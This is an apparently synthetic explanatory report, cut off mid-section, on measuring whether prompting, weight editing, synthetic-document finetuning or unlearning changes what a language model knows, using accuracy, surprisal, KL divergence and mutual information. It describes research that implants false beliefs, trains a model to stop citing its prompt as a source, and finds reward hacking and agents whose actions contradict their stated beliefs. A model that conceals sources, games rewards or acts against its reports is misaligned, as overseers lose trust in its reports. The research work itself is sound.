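# Measuring whether an intervention changes what a language model knows: accuracy, surprisal, KL divergence and mutual information

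## The model, the intervention and the four measures

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training on very large amounts of text also stores facts in the program, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that a cake bakes at about 350°F. Researchers often want to change or remove such a fact, or add a new one. Some want to correct errors or remove private or dangerous material. Others want a test model that acts on a chosen falsehood, so that they can observe its behaviour in a situation they cannot stage. In either case, they need to measure whether they have changed the model's knowledge or only its answers.

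This work often uses four measures. Accuracy counts the answers that match a target. Surprisal, KL divergence and mutual information come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that dates back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). All four apply to any *intervention*, which here means any deliberate change to a model or its input.

### From text to probabilities

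Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then works on that vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as an addition:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

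Here h(ℓ) is the *hidden state*, the vector that each token position has at layer ℓ. The attention term adds information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward term processes each position separately. Each part of a layer only adds to the vector, so a hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out.

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by one more matrix. Out comes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

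p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 1.95, 0.00 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 7, 1 and 2, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities exactly where they were, so a raw logit can move while the output stays put (a trap that Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* mentions).

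The result is the model's *output distribution* for that prompt. The probability of an answer longer than one token is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.10. Researchers can then add up the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer to get an *answer-level distribution*, which the worked example below uses.

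### Four kinds of intervention

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of methods for implanting a fact: prompting, mechanistic editing and finetuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses the same grouping. Unlearning, which aims to remove a fact, is a fourth kind of intervention.

Adding text to the prompt takes the least effort of the interventions. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the system prompt (text that comes before the conversation) contains the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The user then asks roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change, but its hidden states do, because later positions draw on the added text. Removing the text removes the effect. Phrasing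 can matter a good deal, so Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts for their prompting condition, each as convincing as possible, and reported results for the most effective one.

A weight edit goes straight into the stored numbers, without a training run. Slocum and colleagues give the cake example: the sentence about the optimal baking temperature stays the same, and its object changes from 350F to 450F. The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one matrix W inside a feed-forward sublayer as a kind of lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) goes through the steps for an edit that replaces the object France with England. The matrix receives a key vector k\*, which stands for the subject of the sentence, and returns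 a value vector, which leads to the object. ROME finds a new value v\* that leads to England instead, then adds a matrix Δ chosen so that

(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*

The simplest matrix that does this is Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*), a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Adding Δ doesn't change the output for any key at right angles to k\*. (ROME's formula also accounts for the keys that the matrix already stores.) The edit can therefore be very narrow, sometimes too narrow. Meng and colleagues report that edited associations run in only one direction. A model stores the fact that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle separately from the fact that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both takes two edits.

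*Synthetic document finetuning* also changes the weights, but by ordinary training. A language model writes thousands of texts that all treat the chosen claim as true, and the target model trains on them. Slocum and colleagues start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. For the cake claim, that would be a world where everyone bakes at 450°F. A language model then proposes document types such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, drafts documents of each type, and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the trained model brought up the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

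Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety as the usual reasons for a request. The formal definition, as in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), splits the training data into a *forget set* and a *retain set*. The ideal result is the *retrained reference*, the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. One case study in Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues' *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) is a model that researchers altered to forget the Harry Potter books. Its retrained reference would be a model trained from scratch in the same way on all the original data except the books. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model just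 for a comparison, and the survey concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models.

The four kinds overlap, since "unlearning" names a goal and the other three name methods. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, notes that some unlearning techniques change only the input, by putting examples in the prompt that suppress the learned response. Other researchers have used synthetic documents to obscure dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger's method is also a hybrid. They train one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the prompt before it. At test time, they put a new fact in the prompt and do no further training.

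When measuring an intervention's effect, it helps to keep track of what the intervention changed. An edit or a training run can change what the weights store, but a prompt cannot. Even then, a change in some weights does not show that the stored fact changed.

### What goes into each measure

*Accuracy* needs only the model's chosen answer to each question:

accuracy = (questions on which the chosen answer matches the target) / (all questions)

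The chosen answer is usually the one with the highest probability. After an intervention, accuracy can be measured against either the original answer or the implanted one, and the same responses give a different accuracy for each.

*Surprisal* takes a single probability:

s(a) = −log₂ p(a)

Surprisal uses a logarithm because no other function has all the properties wanted from a measure of how surprising an event is. Scarlett (2025) lists these properties in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes on information theory: the measure should never be negative, it should be zero for a certainty, it should shrink without jumps as the event becomes more likely, and its values for two independent events should add. With base 2 the unit is the *bit*, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The two-token answer above has a surprisal of 1.00 + 2.32 = 3.32 bits. With natural logarithms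 the unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits. Work on language models uses both units (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, use natural logs, for instance), so it is worth checking the unit before comparing numbers across papers. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, stresses that "surprise" here is a mathematical term and attributes no feelings to the model.

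*Entropy* takes one whole distribution and gives its average surprisal:

H(P) = Σₐ P(a) log₂ (1 / P(a))

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it has a maximum of log₂ n when n answers are equally likely. Mutual information depends on entropy, though entropy is not itself one of the four measures. People often read entropy as the model's uncertainty, which is fine as long as they don't assume that a less uncertain model is more correct. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a drop in entropy does not by itself make the right answer more probable.

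*KL divergence* takes two distributions over the same set of answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log₂ (P(a) / Q(a))

KL divergence is named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it as a way to tell statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. Scarlett interprets KL(P‖Q) as the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to compress data that follow P with a scheme designed for Q. The value is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q usually changes it, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, and anyone who reports it has to say which distribution came first. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) puts the unedited model first and the edited model second, and uses the result as a continuous measure of how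 far behaviour has drifted.

*Mutual information* needs more than the other three. It takes a joint distribution, that is, the probability of every pair of values that two variables can have together:

I(X;Y) = Σₓ,ᵧ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ] = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The second form is easier to read. It is the uncertainty about Y minus the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. The first form is the KL divergence between the real joint distribution and the one that would hold if X and Y were independent. Suppose X is whether a statement is true, with half the statements true, and Y is a yes-or-no reading from a hidden state that is right nine times out of ten, for true and false statements alike. Then H(Y) is 1 bit, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain once X is known, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If the reading were right half the time, the mutual information would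 be zero. Mutual information can't be calculated from a single prompt, because estimating the joint distribution takes many examples. The estimation is also hard when hidden states have several thousand dimensions.

Scarlett's notes prove the *data processing inequality* for mutual information: processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about something else. This matters when choosing whether to examine a model's answers or its internal states, because the next-token distribution is computed from the last hidden state. The output can therefore carry at most as much information about a fact as that hidden state does, and quite possibly much less.

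### One shift, in bits

In this example, a question has three possible answers. A is the original answer, B is the one an intervention is meant to implant, and C is everything else. The intervention moves a quarter of the total probability from A to B.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Surprisal before (bits) | Surprisal after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.15 |
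| B (implanted) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.32 | 1.51 |
| C (other) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Accuracy does not change. The model's top answer is A both before and after the intervention, so on this question it scores 1 against the original target and 0 against the implanted one both times. This result depends on scoring only the top answer. If the researcher sampled answers from the distribution instead, B would appear 35% of the time, up from 10%. The result also depends on how close B is to overtaking A. With C fixed at 0.20, B becomes the top answer once its probability passes 0.40. A rise from 0.39 to 0.41 would therefore flip both scores, but lower B's surprisal by only 0.07 bits.

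The surprisal of B falls from 3.32 to 1.51 bits. The drop of 1.81 bits is log₂ 3.5, because B becomes 3.5 times as likely.

Entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.51 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers, because the model now spreads probability more evenly across them. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. If the intervention had swapped the probabilities of A and B, giving 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, the model would have strongly favored B instead of A, and the entropy would still be 1.16 bits.

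For the KL divergence from before to after, with the new distribution in first place, the three answers contribute as follows:

KL(after‖before) = 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.70) + 0.35 log₂(0.35/0.10) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.20) = −0.287 + 0.633 + 0 = 0.346 bits

With the old distribution in first place, the sum is

KL(before‖after) = 0.70 log₂(0.70/0.45) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.35) + 0 = 0.446 − 0.181 = 0.265 bits

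The two KL divergences differ because they weight the changes in probability differently. The largest relative change is the increase in B's probability, which KL(after‖before) weights by 0.35 and KL(before‖after) by only 0.10. Converted to nats, the two divergences are 0.240 and 0.184, so a reader who overlooks the units could mistake a difference in units for a difference between models.

The two models' answer distributions for one question do not form a joint distribution, so computing mutual information requires a second variable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick the old model or the new one, asks it the question, and samples an answer. The mutual information between the coin and the answer is 0.073 bits. It would be one bit if you could always tell from the answer which model had produced it, so one answer is very weak evidence here, even though B has become three and a half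 times as likely.

All of these figures also depend on reducing the model's behaviour to three options. Pope and colleagues warn that two models can agree on the first token and then differ in how they elaborate, hedge or justify, and a table like the one above does not show those differences.

### What could have moved the probabilities

A change from 0.10 to 0.35 can happen in at least two ways. A weight edit can partly overwrite the association between the question's subject and A, or a line in the prompt can make the model more likely to write B while leaving that association intact. The numbers can be identical in both cases, because the formulas use only the probabilities, not what caused them. Shannon wrote in 1948 that messages often have meaning but that the semantic aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem", whereas those aspects are central to the question of what a model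 knows.

The second case is easy to find in practice. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, it sometimes went along with the claim, but when it did, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A score based only on whether the answer followed the claim would have counted those responses as successes. The absence of such remarks doesn't establish that the model believes the claim either. Sutradhar and Roger went on to reward a trained model for leaving them out, and they concede that this could teach it to do so without changing how strongly it believes the fact.

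*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) takes two separate measurements on questions about countries and their continents. For a pair such as Kenya and China, it measures how strongly the model prefers "Africa" to "Asia" as an answer, and how close a later hidden state is to a reference point for each continent. It keeps the measurements separate because an intervention can change the answer without changing the representation of the fact. They also have different units, so neither can replace the other.

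In the A/B/C example, we observe only the model's output. The surprisal of B fell from 3.32 bits to 1.51, but we can't tell from any of the numbers whether the model now holds a different fact or only answers differently.

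## What would count as a change in knowledge

To tell whether a model holds a new fact or only answers differently, a researcher first has to decide what "holds a new fact" means. It could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

| Claim | What bears on it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers this prompt differently | Accuracy, surprisal or KL divergence on the prompt | The same output distribution before and after |
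| The model uses the new content across wordings, inferences and tasks | Accuracy and surprisal on questions whose answers depend on the fact | The old answers to those questions |
| A probe can decode the content from hidden states | Mutual information between hidden states and the fact | Decoding no better than chance (which rules out only the probes tried) |
| Someone can recover the content from the weights | Accuracy or surprisal after an attempt at recovery, such as brief retraining | Recovery no easier than from a model that never learned the content |

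KL divergence appears only in the first row because it measures the size of a shift but not its direction. It can be large whether the model shifts toward the implanted answer or toward nonsense.

A sentence in the prompt saying that New York City is the capital of Canada can make the first three claims true. It can't affect the fourth, because the weights stay the same. The third claim needs careful wording, because the hidden states carry the words "New York City" simply because the model has just processed them. The probe should decode whether the model treats the sentence as true.

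In unlearning, the researcher hopes that the claims are false, which is harder to establish than that they are true. Recovering the fact once shows that it is not gone, but even many failed attempts don't prove that it is, because a better attempt might succeed. The strictest test compares the model with the retrained reference.

### Which other answers should change

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) presents tests for the second claim. The paper uses the word "belief" because philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, and an implanted falsehood can't be true. In this report, "knowledge" means only information that the model carries. One example in the paper is the sentence "A viper is a vertebrate". If a model's true-or-false answer for that sentence changes, its answers should also change for a paraphrase and for anything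 the sentence entails, such as that a viper has a brain. Its answer on whether a viper is venomous should stay the same.

The models had only about 100 million parameters, and they did poorly. They gave matching answers to paraphrases 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. When a model correctly accepted a statement, it got the entailed statement right 85.6% of the time. The contrapositive (no brain, so not a vertebrate) held only 16.5% of the time.

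Edits also changed answers about related facts. For instance, editing which award a person received should not change the answer about where she studied. With the best editing method, such answers stayed the same 48% of the time, compared with 64% for randomly chosen questions. Testing only random questions will therefore underestimate the damage.

We can infer little about today's far larger models from these percentages, but the test design is still useful. However, it counts a belief as updated only when the top answer changes. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this misses shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same, such as B's rise from 0.10 to 0.35 in the earlier example.

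A deeper difficulty is that often nobody can say which answers ought to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should absorb new information. Suppose a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Are they both American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else? Or suppose biologists discover a species and the model learns that it is a vertebrate. The probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. (The 2021 paper had used almost the same pair as its example of two unrelated facts.)

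The 2024 paper gets round this by using an artificial world in which the right answers can be calculated. The researchers trained a model from scratch on generated sentences in which, for example, attending an architecture school made someone more likely to be an architect. They then edited the model and compared its probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The edits generalised poorly even in this artificial world. For real facts, it is safest to use questions whose answers follow almost certainly from the edited fact.

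### Standards for calling something a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when something decoded from hidden states deserves to be called a belief. They propose four conditions, all of them matters of degree:

- *Accuracy*: the decoded verdicts are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the verdicts respect logic and survive rewording.
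- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method works across subjects, from cities to plants.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, so altering the representation changes the answers in the way that altering a belief would.

No single condition is enough. A probe can be accurate because it detects a property that happens to coincide with truth in the test set, such as "most Westerners believe this". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to the test set of one published probe, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence has the same weakness, because most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly coherent. Use is hard to test because a model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs.

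To apply the accuracy condition to an implanted falsehood, researchers must first show that the probe is accurate on settled facts. Its result on the implanted falsehood counts as evidence only after that. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how beliefs should change over time, whether through training or within a conversation, which is the situation an intervention creates.

They looked inside the model partly because its behaviour offered so little evidence in 2024. Models now act as agents, so there is more behaviour to observe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use behaviour alone. They start from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief predicts its actions well enough. They leave open whether this view is right about what belief is, and test only whether attributing beliefs to models predicts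 what the models do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. For each case, the models produced 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number per case, the degree of belief, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest.

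For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything.

### The case against belief talk

One sceptical position is that a language model has no beliefs of its own and only simulates speakers who do. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) conclude in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that with such systems it is "role-play all the way down", and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally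 well, so it had not chosen one at the start.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small language model on 10,000 short synthetic documents from three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The documents had no author labels, but a linear readout of the model's hidden state after five statements identified the author type with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial hidden state to the average for A-type documents made the model write A-type text 89% of the time. The model could imitate a believer in A, but it had no consistent view across documents. Andreas argues that beliefs here exist only for the individual speakers being modelled, and he cites earlier work by Hase and colleagues as mistakenly attributing them to the whole model.

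The argument is strongest for models trained only to predict text, which are the focus of Shanahan and colleagues. Hase and colleagues (2024) note that later training pushes a model towards one truthful voice, but add that nobody knows how far. Herrmann and Levinstein object to the inference itself, because training a model to predict text does not determine how the model does it. The model may do it partly by keeping track of what is true.

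Smolin and Wilder's data partly support each side. They had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from the reasoning the model had just written, so some of what looks like belief depends on the conversation and not only on the weights.

Researchers can measure an intervention's effects without settling this dispute, as long as they specify which speaker the model is writing as. An edit might change the default assistant's answers but not what the model writes in a news article or as another character, so a test should include several speakers.

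### Output preference

Output preference can be defined using only the model's behaviour. The definition uses a *target prompt*, which the intervention was meant to affect, and *dependent questions*, which do not state the implanted fact but would have different answers if it were true. An intervention has changed an **output preference** if it changes the answer to the target prompt but the change does not carry over to the dependent questions.

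Suppose an edit makes a model answer "450°F" when asked how hot an oven should be for a cake. Researchers test the model before and after the edit on 100 requests that depend on this temperature, such as writing a recipe or the control code for a smart oven. Four responses fit 450°F before the edit, and seven do afterwards. The increase is three percentage points, so although the edit altered the weights, it changed little beyond the model's preferred answer to the original question.

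Carry-over needs a baseline, because models don't apply ordinary facts perfectly either. The 16.5% for reversed inferences came from unedited models. The fairest baseline is how well the same model answers similar questions about a fact it learned in its original training. Surprisal is useful here too, because the answers that fit the new fact may all have become more likely without any of them becoming the model's top answer.

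A change that meets this definition by carrying over to related tasks may still not be a change in what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false fact in the prompt used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged.

### Hard cases

Role-play is a test of the definition, and in one study it mostly changed the model's output preferences. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Darwin. The model took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace. The researchers then had it assert false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. When asked whether it was sure, the model stood by the claim only 14% of the time, and it reasoned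 from the claim in a follow-up question 35% of the time. A truth probe's score moved by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

A more intensive form of character training raised the two rates to 62% and 70%. This result is harder to classify because the character's instructions stayed in the prompt at test time. A model playing Darwin well *should* reason from Darwin's beliefs, so the dependent questions also have to be asked out of character. The probe moved further, by 0.12, which suggests some internal change, but Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

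A model can meet the definition by refusing to answer, even if it still has the knowledge. If an unlearning method makes a model decline every question about Harry Potter, its answers to the target prompt and the dependent questions all change together, which looks like perfect carry-over. But Oliver's Notes points out that refusal training can redirect a model's output while leaving the internal trace of the answer intact. Only evidence on the third and fourth claims can show whether the content is gone.

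Leaving refusals out of the score creates a different problem, because the two models are then scored on different sets of questions. Slocum and colleagues scored only actual answers. On some questions about events after the model's training data ended, their original model refused about 50% of the time and the finetuned one about 20%. With 100 questions, that would compare 50 answers with 80, and at least 30 of the 80 would be to questions the original model had declined. It is better to report the refusal rate alongside the score.

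Hedging is difficult to measure because a model can express doubt in two ways. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model that is 80% confident about the title of Beyoncé's latest album can either give that title a probability of 0.8, or give it a probability of 1 and then add that it is 80% sure. The title's surprisal is 0.32 bits in the first case and zero in the second, so an intervention that only teaches the model to add "I'm not sure" won't change it. The model's decisions, such as whether it accepts a bet at given odds, can help measure its confidence. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90% as well as all the remaining evidence combined. Stated probabilities are less reliable for weaker models.

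Finally, a model's actions can contradict what it reports. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a model navigate a small maze described in text. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked but went that way anyway. Reasoning before each move made its actions fit its decoded beliefs better, but a probe then located it in the maze correctly only 13% of the time, down from 35%, so the improvement apparently didn't come from a better representation of the maze.

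Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this kind of mismatch into a test based on mutual information. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability p sums up everything the model knows about the patient's condition θ, then the model's decision A should add no information about it:

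I(A; θ | p) = 0

All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the test. The failures were generally small for the stronger models. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the condition reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for the others. A pass would not have proved much, since a model that stated probabilities and made decisions at random would also pass.

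An intervention could therefore change a model's statements without changing its decisions, or the reverse. A single carry-over score would average the two effects, so dependent questions that require a statement need a separate score from those that require a decision.

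## Scoring answers with accuracy and surprisal

Suppose a researcher edits a model to give Syria instead of the United States as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) uses this example. To score the edit, the researcher needs a set of prompts, a list of accepted answers, and a rule for turning the model's probabilities into a number.

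### From a prompt to a score

The obvious prompt to test is the one the edit targeted, "The name of the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is". A model can complete this prompt correctly by memorising a string of words, so Hasegawa and colleagues also test a paraphrase, "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". Testing several paraphrases is better than testing one. The prompts should be identical before and after the edit, because small differences in formatting can also change the probabilities.

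The list of answers should include every reasonable wording, such as "USA" and "United States" for the old answer. When one wording begins with another, adding their probabilities would count the longer one twice. For example, the probability of "United States" already includes every response that continues with "of America".

The probability of each answer comes from the chain of token probabilities described earlier. It's easier to add logarithms than to multiply many small numbers, which a computer may round to zero:

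log₂ P(a | q) = Σₜ log₂ p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the prompt and aₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The program feeds the model the prompt and then the answer's tokens one at a time, and records the probability the model gives each token before feeding it in. The answer's surprisal is minus the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

Long answers have more tokens and therefore tend to have higher surprisal. Many researchers correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, which can reverse a result. Say "Syria" is one token with probability 0.20, and "United States of America" is four tokens with probabilities 0.15, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The total surprisals are 2.32 and 3.04 bits, so "Syria" is the more likely answer. Per token, they are 2.32 and 0.76 bits, so "United States of America" scores much better, because the three tokens after "United" are easy to predict and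 lower the average.

Neither rule is always better. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared them on multiple-choice tests with the largest GPT-3 model. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, dividing by length raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2%, but on a set of easy school science questions it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%.

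When comparing one answer before and after an intervention, total surprisal is a better choice than the per-token average. The answer's length doesn't change, so dividing by it only rescales the result. Unlike the average, the total also converts directly to the answer's probability, which can be added to the probabilities of other wordings.

The last step is to subtract the surprisal after the intervention from the surprisal before it for each prompt, then average the differences. It also helps to look at the probabilities, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers surprisal by about 10 bits, yet the model would still almost never give the answer.

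### Yes-or-no scores in editing benchmarks

Editing benchmarks usually make one comparison per prompt, between the probabilities of the new and old answers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced two such scores and CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. The Efficacy Score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one. The Efficacy Magnitude is the average of P(new) − P(old).

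*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the yes-or-no version, counting an edit as successful if the new answer has lower surprisal per token than the old one. It makes the same comparison on paraphrases, and checks that the correct answer remains likelier than the edit's new answer on prompts about neighbouring facts. After about 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its method scored 99.90% on the original prompts and its closest rival, AlphaEdit, scored 99.79%. Both scores are so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the two methods. The gap was wider on neighbouring facts, at 75.68% against 73.25%.

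The comparison ignores the size of the gap between the two probabilities. In the earlier A/B/C example, the edit fails the test because A is still more probable than B (0.45 to 0.35), even though the edit closed most of the gap by raising P(new) − P(old) from −0.60 to −0.10. Conversely, an edit passes if the new answer has probability 0.02 and the old one 0.01, even though the model gives some other answer 97% of the time.

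Hasegawa and colleagues found a related gap between probability and accuracy. They applied three editing methods to ten models of 3 to 8 billion parameters: ROME, MEND (which uses a small trained network to compute the weight change) and IKE (which puts the new fact in the prompt). Their main score groups answers by probability and adds up the signed differences between probability and accuracy in each group. The groups cancel out, leaving

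miscalibration = mean probability of the answer − accuracy

If the new answer has probability 0.45 on each of ten paraphrases and is the model's most likely answer every time, accuracy is 1 and the score is −0.55. The model is underconfident, since its answers are right more often than would be expected from their probabilities.

On paraphrased prompts, ROME and IKE made most models more underconfident than they had been about the original facts; accuracy rose more than the answers' probabilities did. MEND's results were erratic, and it sometimes failed to install the new fact. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that nothing drives an editing method to continue once the new answer is more probable than the others, but they add that this still needs a quantitative theory. Competing wordings of the new answer could also lower its measured probability.

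Other benchmarks count matching tokens, which can inflate accuracy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a Llama 2 chat model had got wrong. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average fell to 38.5% when the edited models wrote their own answers and another language model graded them.

Much of the inflation came from *teacher forcing*, which means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens regardless of what it would have written. For example, one test question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the target answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose each name is one token. The edited model gives "Horacio" a probability of only 0.01, but with "Horacio" already in the input, it gives "Coppola" a probability of 0.95. The model gets half marks on a token-matching score, even though it would produce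 the full answer less than 1% of the time.

Teacher forcing is correct for calculating surprisal, because the formula above needs exactly those conditional probabilities. Their product, the probability of the full answer, is 0.0095, which gives a surprisal of 6.7 bits. But it is a mistake to treat the matched tokens as an answer that the model gave.

Benchmarks also cut off the model's response at the length of the target, which hides anything that follows. The score for GRACE, a method that stores edits in an added memory, fell from 98.3% to 1.2% under the stricter test, mainly because its models gave the right answer and then kept generating text with errors. That is certainly a failure for anyone who wants to use the model, but the new fact did reach the output, so whether the edit failed depends on the claim.

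### Movement below the top answer

In Twenty Questions, a player may learn a great deal from fifteen replies before the right answer becomes their top guess. When a model plays, each reply is a small intervention because it adds new text to the prompt.

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) follows the log-probability of the true answer from turn to turn. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, give the formula. The belief bₜ is the probability of the secret word after the game so far and a short added phrase, "Is the secret". The change at turn t is

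ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

which is the drop in the secret word's surprisal. If its probability goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, the change is 2 bits, though any guess would probably still be wrong. One yes-or-no reply can be worth more than a bit when it's unexpected, but a player with well-founded probabilities gains at most one bit per reply on average.

The 2025 paper reports that Qwen3 models had trouble updating their beliefs even when the quality of the questions was held constant. Auzina and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models follow games played by a larger model, and found that belief in the secret word rose steadily on average, and faster in games that ended in a win. Both findings can be true, since a belief can rise every turn and still rise much less than the replies warrant. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates how beliefs develop as evidence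 accumulates over a conversation.

Auzina and colleagues then rewarded models for questions that raised this belief. Their 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a model whose reward did not include belief changes and 13.3% before either kind of training. Its belief also rose faster over the course of a game. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 24.8%, but its belief curve barely differed from its curve before training. It may have learned to ask better questions without getting better at using the replies. Surprisal alone would not have shown that improvement, though it does show progress in the middle of a game, which accuracy does not.

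Accuracy and surprisal can also disagree, and the disagreement can be useful. According to the 2025 paper, tracking a model's beliefs can expose reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

### When accuracy falls but the fact remains

A model's accuracy can drop because it has lost knowledge or only because it has lost the habit of answering in the required form. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) built an experiment to distinguish these two causes.

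One experiment used invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. A new model trained on ordinary statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people. It then trained on questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier data. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

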